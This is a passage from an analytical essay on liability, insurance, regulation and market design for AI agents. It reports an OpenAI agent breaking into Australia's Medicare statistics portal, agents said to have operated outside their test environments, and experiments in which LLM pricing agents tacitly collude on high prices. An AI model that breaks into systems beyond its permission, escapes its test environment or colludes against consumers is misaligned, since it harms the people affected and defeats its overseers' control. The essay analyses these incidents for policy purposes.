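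Courts do not usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the exact accident, which makes foreseeability a smaller obstacle to holding providers liable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and it exploded. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so the House of Lords held the employer liable. Similarly, a provider can't predict a specific accident, such as a flood, but it can predict that an agent told to cut bills will sometimes turn off something important. As more incidents are published, providers will find it harder to argue that they could not foresee this kind of harm.

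The law makes some people pay for harm even if they couldn't have foreseen it. Under England's Animals Act 1971, a person who keeps a tiger is liable for injuries it causes, even if the cage was strong. The keeper can't control everything the tiger does but did decide to keep one. The same reasoning fits a company that decides how much testing an AI agent gets and which systems it may enter. It fits a household badly, because the household only used a product that millions of others use.

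California has taken a smaller step. Its law AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who built, altered or used an AI from blaming the AI itself, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Defendants may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, so the law does not resolve the difficulty Hadfield and Koh raised.

Some kinds of harm will be impossible to foresee. Liability can't make anybody more careful about them, so it only determines who bears the loss. A provider can spread a $20,000 loss over a million customers at two cents each, but the neighbour can't.

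### When the defendant cannot pay

All of these rules assume that the defendant has enough money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens otherwise. Suppose a small company operates agents that could cause £10 million of harm, with a 2% chance each year. A precaution costing £60,000 a year would halve that chance:

(0.02 − 0.01) × £10m = £100,000

The precaution is worth taking, because it prevents £100,000 of expected harm. But if the company has only £1 million in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so its own saving is

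(0.02 − 0.01) × £1m = £10,000

The company rationally skips the precaution. If the harm occurs, the company goes bankrupt and the victims are left £9 million short. Neither stricter liability nor larger fines would help, because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have.

Compulsory insurance can fix this if the insurer can check whether the company has taken the precaution. Suppose the law requires £10 million of cover and the insurer charges the expected cost of claims. The premium is £200,000 without the precaution and £100,000 with it, so the company spends £60,000 on the precaution to save £100,000. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge the same premium either way. The victims still get paid, but the company no longer has any reason to be careful, whereas before it was insured it stood to save £10,000. An inspection is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than £40,000,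 which is the £100,000 saved minus the £60,000 spent.

Another solution is to let victims claim from the developer whatever the operator can't pay. The developer then faces an expected cost of £90,000 (1% × £9 million), which the precaution would avoid. It can require operators to take the precaution as a condition of using its model, or build an equivalent into the model. If it has 200 such customers, a £2 million change to the model would replace separate precautions costing £12 million in total.

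| Arrangement | Who decides on the precaution | Saving from a £60,000 precaution | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator liable, no insurance | Operator | £10,000, so no | £1m |
| £10m insurance, insurer can check | Operator | £100,000, so yes | £10m |
| £10m insurance, insurer cannot check | Operator | Nothing, so no | £10m |
| Developer pays what operator cannot | Developer | £90,000, so yes | £10m |

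Developer liability works less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot impose conditions on operators it never deals with. Developer liability also gives developers a reason to turn away small customers. If the harm is large enough, the developer may not be able to pay either.

Insurance also changes which businesses exist. An operator that earns £120,000 a year before these costs would stay open without insurance, since its expected losses are only £20,000. With insurance, it would pay £160,000 for the premium and the precaution, so it would close. On these figures it should close, because the harm it risks costs more than it earns. But insurers have little data on how often agents fail. An insurer that puts the risk at 5% instead of 2% will charge £500,000, which will force useful businesses to close too.

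Insurers' other problem is that copies of a model share its flaws, so claims can arrive all at once. If 1,000 operators take the precaution but a single flaw causes all their failures, insurers would receive no claims in most years and £10 billion of claims in one year in a hundred. A private insurer would cap its cover well below that or exclude the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with a similar risk in American nuclear power. Each reactor operator buys private insurance for a first layer of claims, and after a larger accident all of them must contribute to a common fund. This gives the operators an interest in one another's safety. Companies whose agents run on the same model have at least as much reason to share such a fund.

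For small losses of the user's own money, private schemes may arrive before legislation. Fortune reported on the Agentic Risk Standard, which researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies published in April 2026. The standard is meant to do for agents what escrow, insurance and clearinghouses do for other transactions. In one example, an agent told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars makes an unauthorised bet with borrowed money and loses it all. Escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until the work is done, would protect the agent's fee but not the $10,000, so insurance matters more. Neither would compensate other people the agent harmed unless the insurance policy also covered them.

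### What regulators and courts now say

On 30 October 2026 Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law and regulation apply to personal AI agents and how the four will work together as use of such agents grows. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), one of the four, had already given businesses the most concrete guidance. According to CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is responsible for what an agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or provides the agent. A breach can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and it may also have to compensate its customers. New Zealand's Commerce Commission took the same position on 18 November, including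 for pricing software bought from outside suppliers, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026).

That guidance deals with a company's agent that misleads the company's customers. A household's own agent raises a different problem, because the household is the principal and the agent's supplier may try to shift the risk onto the household in the small print. On 24 November, the day Meta launched Muse in Britain, the CMA stated that suppliers must understand and act on the risks of their agents, and that their terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible (CMA, 2026). Meta changed its terms after the regulator intervened. Fair terms help the household recover its own losses from Meta, but the neighbour is not Meta's customer. Ordinary negligence and product liability law still apply to the neighbour's losses.

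Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at a Reuters event on 25 September that it was too early for new laws, because nobody had shown that product liability and consumer protection law were inadequate. He objected to language that treats agents like people, since companies could use it to escape responsibility. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he argued, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* calls his remarks the clearest message yet from an administration official. Five days after the event, reports emerged that the FTC had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR, partly about agents that had operated outside their test environments.

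This is a change of emphasis for Ferguson. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, on the grounds that other people would have done the deceiving. The two positions are compatible if the distinction is between a tool that somebody else misuses and one that causes damage when its owner uses it. But his comparison only covers a tool that follows instructions. In the flood, the household asked for a lower bill and got a burst pipe, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the household or the provider should be responsible for the damage.

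The FTC is also a poor source of compensation. Its main power is over unfair and deceptive practices. It doesn't have to prove intent to use that power, but it usually can't fine a company for a first violation. The Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) also took away its easiest way of recovering money for victims.

The European Union has gone furthest in changing the law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. A claimant must still prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but need not prove carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows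 that a defect is likely. A provider can be liable as the manufacturer of the product, and a developer as the manufacturer of a component.

The directive also responds to Hadfield and Koh's difficulty. Its preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. But a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that no scientific or technical knowledge available at the time could have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. Courts will have to decide whether the general knowledge that models behave unpredictably is enough to defeat this defence. It probably should be, since otherwise manufacturers could use the defence most easily for the systems they understand least.

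The neighbour could claim under this directive because the flat is private property. A shop in the same place could not, because the directive excludes property used only for business. A household whose agent had signed a ruinous energy contract could not claim either, because it has lost only money.

Britain may make some of the same changes. Its present law dates from 1987. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation open until 14 January 2027, finds that claimants may have significant difficulty proving that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The Law Commission provisionally proposes to cover AI systems, add online marketplaces to the list of possible defendants, and introduce a presumption of defect that the defendant can rebut.

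Courts have so far refused to treat the software as the responsible party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars. The Ninth Circuit also treated Perplexity's Assistant as a tool. The company that sells a tool might be liable as well as the business that uses it. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, the court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which would make it directly liable. That ruling only allowed the case to continue and didn't decide who will pay.

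Companies divide the risk among themselves by contract. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis PYMNTS summarised, warns that these contracts don't bind consumers or regulators. They can still affect victims indirectly, because a provider that has promised to cover the developer's losses may go bankrupt when several claims arrive at once. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain, especially for developers.

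### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In one Australian case, the responsible company is easy to identify, but making it pay is still difficult. Early on 19 June 2026, OpenAI was running an agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) comes from documents the government tabled in parliament.

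OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. OpenAI reported that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

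OpenAI was the developer, provider and principal, so no user could share the blame. Yet it may not be criminally liable. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), explained that an offence such as unauthorised access to restricted data requires intention or knowledge. An agent is not a legal person, so it can't have either. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company did, which is very difficult if nobody there directed or foresaw the break-in. American law has the same gap. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified to the Senate that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to access a computer intentionally.

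Negligence fits better because it depends on what the company should have done. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that preventing such break-ins can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. Disconnecting it would have ruled out much of the research task, but OpenAI could have limited the agent to a list of approved sites. Dana McKay of RMIT University said that developers program these models to overcome obstacles, which makes it hard to call the result unforeseeable. OpenAI's description of "actions we did not intend" would therefore be a weak defence in a civil case.

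The weakness of a civil case is that there is so little to claim. The deputy prime minister called the incident relatively minor, and the damages might amount to some days of work by security staff. A company of OpenAI's size would hardly notice. A minor break-in can nevertheless reveal a fault in a company's controls that could later cause a disaster too large for it to pay for. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that courts should add punitive damages in such cases. Suppose a fault produces 1,000 minor break-ins for each disaster that costs £10 billion, and the company could pay only £2 billion of that. To make it face the full risk, a court would add the missing £8 billion in instalments:

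£8bn ÷ 1,000 = £8m per break-in

The logic is sound, but nobody knows the ratio. If there are 100,000 minor break-ins per disaster, the right figure is £80,000.

Large penalties also discourage companies from looking for breaches. OpenAI found this breach by examining its own records, and Services Australia might never have noticed it. Suppose a company pays £8 million if it reports a breach and has a 10% chance of exposure if it stays silent. Reporting saves it money on average only if the penalty for concealment is above £80 million. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and national standards due that year may include a duty to report such incidents. For that duty to work, the penalty for late reporting has to be much larger than the penalty for the breach.

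Services Australia could also have prevented the breach by fixing its portal. Making OpenAI pay for everything would reduce the pressure on public agencies to secure their systems, although AI agents that probe thousands of sites make every old weakness more dangerous. Courts usually reduce the damages awarded to a victim who was also careless. The company that sold the insecure software may also be responsible for the weakness. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that in October the British government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, which could lead to claims against such companies.

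### Giving the agent legal standing

Some scholars think that giving agents legal status could provide a culprit where Australian prosecutors lack one, a source of compensation for victims when the operator has no money, or both. Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that this does not require deciding whether an AI is conscious. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems, and that lawmakers can separate. There is a precedent in maritime law, where a creditor can sue a ship itself and a court can seize and sell it, which is useful when the owner is hidden or far away.

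Hadfield and Koh describe what it would take for an agent to be sued like a company. The agent would have to hold assets under its own name and control, and a court, or some digital equivalent, would have to be able to seize them. For example, an agent might have to keep £50,000 in an account before anyone could make a contract with it. The neighbour could then sue the agent without finding out whether the provider, the developer or the heating manufacturer was at fault, but could collect no more than the account contained.

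*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes giving agents duties without rights. An agent would have to obey a broad set of laws and refuse instructions to break them. The paper's concern is "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and will commit crimes for them. A human employee may refuse an illegal order for fear of prison, but an agent built only for obedience would carry it out. Since agents don't fear prison, developers would have to train them to follow the law. The paper argues that governments in particular should not be allowed to use agents that don't follow it.

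Duties of this kind might also close the gap that Hattie and Ohm describe. If the law recognised that an agent can break into a computer intentionally, a court could find that it had done so and hold the company responsible, much as it does with employees. The Medicare agent would have breached its duty when it went around the portal's restrictions. These duties are harder to apply when the law is unclear. Lawyers often disagree about whether collecting data from a website is legal, and an agent that refused whenever there was doubt would be of little use. An agent that obeyed every law would also have to obey bad ones, including laws in some countries that make it a crime to criticise the government.

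Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would give advanced AI systems that have their own goals the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, mainly to protect people. Without such rights, they argue, humans and these AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other side gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would get more if neither attacked than if both did.

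If each side also gains 1 per period from trading, and the discount factor is 0.9, continued peace is worth another 10. Leaving the other side alone now yields 13, compared with 5 for attacking. This only works if the AI has enforceable rights, because otherwise people could take its work without paying. Trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. The value of trade with humans might also shrink as AI systems learn to do everything themselves, and owning property would let them build up the means to win a conflict. The argument has little bearing on a shopping agent, which has no stake of its own to protect.

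Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also cover animals and features of the landscape. These bans block the corporate model and the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. They probably don't prevent a legislature from giving agents duties, and they leave open which human pays. There may also be a way around them. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern (2015) argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, put a program in charge through its operating agreement and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. Other lawyers dispute that courts would accept this. If courts did, software could in effect own property and make contracts without being a legal person.

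The main objection to standing is that owners would use it to shed liability. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant raised this objection in *Of, for, and by the People* in 2017, the same year the European Parliament suggested creating "electronic persons". More than 150 experts later signed an open letter against that idea, and the European Commission never proposed it. In the earlier example, an operator with £20 million in assets would take the £60,000 precaution because it would have to pay for the whole £10 million harm. If it could move the agent into a separate legal person with £100,000 in the bank, the precaution would save only £1,000 and would not be worth taking.

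Owners can already limit their liability by setting up a subsidiary, and the law has developed remedies, such as minimum capital, compulsory insurance and, in cases of abuse, making the parent company pay. But these remedies are imperfect even for companies, which take some effort to create and run, whereas a provider could create a million agents in an afternoon.

A better reply is to have the agent's assets supplement the owner's liability instead of replacing it. The neighbour would collect first from the agent's account and then from the provider. This removes the danger, but it also removes most of the benefit of making the agent a person, since a law could require the provider to keep the same £50,000 deposit without doing so.

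Standing is more useful when an agent has no identifiable owner, for instance when whoever started it has disappeared and it pays for its own computing with cryptocurrency. Leibo and colleagues have such cases in mind when they speak of creating a target that can be sanctioned. But a court would have to find and freeze the agent's money, and an agent that nobody controls has no reason to keep its money where a court can reach it. The company that rents out the computers is easier to find. A law could forbid it to run any agent that has neither a registered owner nor insurance, and make it liable for the damage if it does.

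## Setting rules for markets in which agents trade

Households, suppliers, employers and landlords can all use agents, so both sides of a deal can search, haggle and draft terms with almost no effort. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that this makes it practical to use some market designs that economists have long known about but that demanded too much work from participants.

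One example is deferred acceptance, which Gale and Shapley published in 1962. In a labour market where each employer has one vacancy, it would work like this:

1. Each job seeker applies to the employer she ranks first.
2. Each employer provisionally keeps its best applicant and rejects the others.
3. Rejected seekers apply to the next employer on their lists. An employer that receives a better applicant drops the one it was keeping.
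4. When no rejected seeker has anywhere left to apply, the provisional matches become final.

Applicant-proposing deferred acceptance matches job seekers with employers using each side's ranking of the other. It leaves no seeker and employer who would both prefer each other to the matches they got, and a seeker can't get a better job by misstating her preferences. American hospitals recruit new doctors with a version of this procedure. Most labour markets don't, partly because each seeker would have to rank hundreds or thousands of vacancies, which an AI agent with an accurate account of her preferences could do overnight.

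Bargaining changes too, because agents don't get tired of it. An agent could start negotiating a summer rental more than a year ahead, with dozens of landlords at once. It could also ask questions that people avoid. A job seeker may not ask about maternity leave because she fears what the employer will infer, but if every seeker's agent asks every permitted question, the question reveals nothing about her.

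Prices won't necessarily fall when agents search for people. The internet mostly didn't make prices uniform, though many economists expected it to. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to respond to better search by making prices harder to compare.

### Agents that know their principals imperfectly

A matching procedure can only use the preferences that agents report. In Annie Liang's model, AI "clones" search for matches on people's behalf with almost no effort, but once enough traits matter, the clones' small errors in representing those people outweigh this advantage. More searching doesn't help, because it can only find a better match for the clone, not for the person it misrepresents.

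Shahidi and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to delegate a task when their preferences are easy to convey to an agent. Someone selling a home cares mainly about the price and the speed of the sale, so an agent needs to learn only one trade-off. A buyer may care about dozens of things, such as the commute, the schools and the light in the kitchen.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent can learn about a person in a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Anthropic's model Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It also found that the market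 fell short mostly because agents lacked information, not because they traded badly.

A labour market that used rankings of this quality would produce matches that are stable according to those rankings, but that many people would want to leave. It would probably be better for the agent to cut a thousand vacancies to ten and let the person rank those.

### When one side has the better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran for 69 employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with $100 budgets then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system, and the employees could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned, and the employees then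 met to exchange the goods.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a buyer with the weaker agent paid roughly 12% more. At that rate, a household that spent $5,000 a year on goods with negotiable prices would lose about $600. The true effect may be smaller, since Opus agents may have picked better opportunities.

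Participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically whichever model had made them (4.05 and 4.06, where 4 is fair to both sides). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. The sample is too small to show that people can't tell the difference, but there is good reason to expect them to miss it. As Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?*, they could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. When a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, its owner had no way of knowing that an Opus agent had sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another run.

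Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether stronger models bargain better. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The seller's model affected the outcome much more than the buyer's, so a consumer may gain less from upgrading her agent than a shop would from upgrading its own. However, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between model size and bargaining success, except among Google's Gemini models.

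*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. Liang and Xu had nine models negotiate a supply contract 9,840 times, with a buyer who knew the likely demand and a seller who didn't. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none. But how the two sides divided the gains depended more on which company made the model than on how strong it was. When models from the same company bargained with each other, the buyer received 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models.

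An agent's results may also depend on who writes its instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, let people write instructions for buying and selling agents, and compared the results with negotiations between humans in the same setting. Outcomes varied at least as much with agents as without them, and depended on who had written the instructions. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) calls skill at instructing agents "machine fluency" and describes it as a possible new source of inequality. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices. Fluency may have mattered less there because Claude interviewed the employees and Anthropic set up the agents' instructions from their answers.

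One instruction can matter a great deal in theory. Rubinstein's standard model of bargaining (1982) has two sides take turns making offers, and the gains shrink for each side with every round. If the first side's discount factor is *a* and the other's is *b*, then

first side's share = (1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a* × *b*)

When both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, the first side gets 53%. If the first side instructs its agent to act as though its discount factor were 0.99, and the other side believes this, the first side's share rises to 92%. If both sides do it, the split returns to about half. Liang and Xu told their agents each side's patience, and this setting accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design explained. Outside an experiment, a counterparty has little reason to believe an agent that announces its own patience. Hadfield and Koh worry about a race to the bottom,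 in which principals choose ever tougher agents and destroy the gains they are fighting over. Agents in Liang and Xu's experiment already lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gains to delay, because they needed about three rounds where theory predicted 1.25.

### Remedies for unequal agents

Pattison and colleagues mention two proposals, a baseline agent for everybody and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. They don't expect an easy solution.

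The main benefit of a baseline agent would be preventing disastrous deals. In Liang and Xu's results, moving from the weakest models to the middle group nearly eliminated loss-making contracts. An ordinary program that checks whether a contract loses money would catch many of them and cost less. A baseline agent could also interview its user, as Claude did, so that people who are bad at writing instructions don't suffer for it. It would not close the gap between users, since anybody who can afford a better agent will still buy one.

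Matching agents of similar ability could work when private individuals sell each other things like bicycles. It works poorly in consumer markets, because a traveller with a weak agent can't ask for an airline with an equally weak one. It also leaves weak agents with fewer trading partners. Liang and Xu's results suggest that agents can't be sorted by ability on a single scale.

Disclosure has to include what users can't see. A tester could rerun the same negotiations with different agents, as Anthropic did, and publish a figure such as "users of this agent paid 12% more than users of the best one". That would help people choose an agent, but it wouldn't help those who can't afford the better one.

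Fixed prices make bargaining skill irrelevant, but whether they help buyers depends on competition. Suppose an item costs a shop $10, and half of its customers would pay up to $30 and the other half up to $15. A shop without rivals that must set one price will choose $30, because it earns $20 from half of its customers instead of $5 from all of them. The customers who would pay only $15 then go without, although a bargained price of $12.50 would have suited both them and the shop. If several shops compete, the fixed price falls towards $10, and everybody gets a good deal however well their agent bargains. For household energy, with ten suppliers, fixed tariffs therefore look better than haggling.

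Where several buyers want the same item, an auction can also protect weak agents. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Vickrey showed in 1961 that a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to him. A simple agent that follows this rule does as well as a sophisticated one, as long as it knows what the item is worth to its user. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a way to divide resources fairly among agents. Giving each user's agent the same budget of a special currency would also keep wealth from deciding the result.

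### When sending an offer costs nothing

Applying for a job used to take an evening, which limited how many applications people sent. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents may send employers so many tailored applications that screening candidates becomes more expensive and picking the right one becomes harder.

Suppose 1,000 equally suitable people compete for 100 vacancies, and a job is worth $1,000 more to each of them than her next best option. An employer spends $2 reading each application. A seeker keeps applying as long as her chance of success, multiplied by $1,000, exceeds the cost of applying. If each application takes $20 worth of her time, she stops when her chance falls to 2%, which happens at 50 applicants per vacancy. If agents can apply at no cost, every seeker applies for all 100 vacancies.

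| Rule | Applications per seeker | Applications per vacancy | Reading cost per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications by hand, $20 of time each | 5 | 50 | $100 |
| Agents apply for free | 100 | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| Agents, $2 fee | 50 | 500 | $1,000 |
| Agents, $20 fee | 5 | 50 | $100 |
| Agents, at most five applications | 5 | 50 | $100 |

In every row, each seeker has a 10% chance of getting a job. The extra applications don't improve anyone's chances, but a seeker who stopped sending them while the others continued would be less likely to get a job.

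The $2 fee follows a standard principle in economics, that people should pay for the harm they do to others. It is too low here because an application both takes up the employer's time and reduces every other applicant's chance of getting the job. A fee of $20 covers both, but five applications then cost an unemployed person $100. The time she used to spend applying was lost, but the market's operator could return the fees. If it divided the $100,000 in revenue equally among the 1,000 seekers, each would get $100 regardless of how many applications she had sent.

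Caps on applications avoid the payment. They also restore some of the information lost when applications are free, since a seeker who may choose only five employers shows real interest in each. Economists have used a milder version in their own job market since 2006. Candidates may apply to as many employers as they like, but the American Economic Association will tell only two of them that the candidate is especially interested. A cap is harder on people who are often rejected, because they may need more than five attempts. It also fails if people can open extra accounts, so it needs something like proof of personhood.

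Employers can respond by using their own agents to read applications. At two cents each, a thousand would cost $20 to read. But the employer still can't tell who would accept an offer, and automated reading introduces a bias. Laurito and colleagues, whose experiments Baronchelli describes, found that language models choosing between comparable items favoured those with descriptions written by language models, more than human judges did. Applicants could therefore be passed over just because they wrote their own letters.

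The same logic applies beyond hiring. Shahidi and colleagues expect social networks to charge for posts and shops to charge for listings. Cloudflare's "pay-per-crawl" feature already lets websites charge programs for visiting.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers use agents to set prices, and these agents can settle on high prices that no human ordered. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and knew nothing about the market, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, then gradually returned to the high price.

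Such punishment makes high prices profitable to maintain. Suppose two shops each earn $10,000 a week at the competitive price and $15,000 at a high one. A shop that undercuts the other earns $22,000 for one week, after which both return to the competitive price for good. With a weekly discount factor *d*, keeping the price high is better if

15 ≥ 22 × (1 − *d*) + 10 × *d*

which gives *d* ≥ 0.58. If five shops share the same market, each earns only $6,000 at the high price and $4,000 at the competitive one, but an undercutter still takes $22,000. The threshold rises to 0.89.

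A week's delay costs almost nothing at ordinary interest rates, so human shopkeepers are easily patient enough to meet either condition. But they have difficulty settling on a high price, because it is illegal for them to discuss prices with each other. The experiments are worrying because they suggest that software can settle on a high price without any discussion.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer extended the result to language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes to harmless-looking phrases in the instructions affected how far prices rose. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they were acting to avoid price wars.

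German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Better demand forecasting should also have helped stations without nearby competitors, so reduced competition is the more likely explanation.

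Newer experiments show how easily the effect breaks down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) had language models set prices repeatedly, with instructions about how much to value future profits. Agents told to care only about present profits priced competitively. Patient agents raised prices above the competitive level by about 22% in groups of two, 36% in groups of three, 11% in groups of four and 3% in groups of five. When a language model competed with a simple learning program like those of Calvano and colleagues, the pair did not sustain high prices within 1,000 periods, apparently because the program could not interpret the language model's signals. But better models have not eliminated the problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion in experiments with groups of Claude agents.

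Competition law was not written for markets in which AI agents trade. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, which involves meetings, messages or written agreements, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other's moves. American law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it allows a firm to keep its price high because it expects its rival to do the same. Authorities have an easier case when competitors share a supplier that pools their data. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used confidential information from competing landlords to recommend rents.

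*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) sets out to test three ways to reduce tacit collusion: changing the agents' instructions, making the agents pay expected damages, and adding another active participant to the market.

Rules about what companies may tell their pricing agents are easy to evade. A regulator could ban phrases such as "avoid price wars", but Fish and colleagues found that innocent wording can have a similar effect. A company might try twenty neutral prompts and keep the one that earned the most, without mentioning its rivals in any of them. Testing how an agent sets prices would therefore be better than reading its instructions.

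Damages deter high prices if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. In the example with two shops, the high price brings each an extra $5,000 a week. If authorities detect one case in five, they would have to charge each shop more than $25,000 for each week of high prices. It is hard to establish what the competitive price would have been, and without evidence of an agreement, a court might punish shops whose costs had simply gone up. Later work has tested sanctions in simulated markets before anyone applies them to real ones.

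Adding competitors has the clearest support, both from the arithmetic and from the fall from 36% to 3%. This gives competition authorities a reason to be stricter about mergers that leave two or three sellers when those sellers use pricing agents. Where a market has room for only two petrol stations, it might be worth trying a rule that neighbouring rivals may not use the same pricing software, although the evidence for mixing software covers only one combination of programs.

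Online platforms could also discourage collusion by showing customers the sellers who cut their prices, an approach that Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied. If the undercutting shop in the example earned $28,000 in its good week instead of $22,000, the discount factor needed for collusion would rise from 0.58 to 0.72. For simple learning programs, the design of the software may matter more. According to Hadfield and Koh, some researchers think that these programs keep prices high because they stop experimenting too early, and that forcing them to try more prices restores competition.

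### When every agent makes the same mistake

Producers learn from prices what people want, and agents' mistakes can interfere with this even if no sellers collude. Suppose a shop has 5,000 heaters and 10,000 people each want one, valuing it at amounts spread evenly from $50 to $150. The highest price that sells all the heaters is $100. Now suppose the agents buying for these people misjudge a heater's value to them by $20.

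If a random half of the agents guess too high and the other half too low, the price stays at $100. But about 1,000 of the heaters go to the wrong people, because some who value them at $90 buy one and some who value them at $110 don't. If all the agents run on one model that guesses $20 too high, the price rises to $120. The right people still get the heaters, since the error doesn't change who wants one most, but together they pay $100,000 too much. The higher price also leads manufacturers to build more heaters than people want.

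A shared mistake in the other direction would lower the price to $80 and benefit buyers, at least until manufacturers cut production. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which AI agents' distorted choices reduce prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. A provider whose agents make up much of the demand might deliberately bias them this way to bargain for all its users at once.

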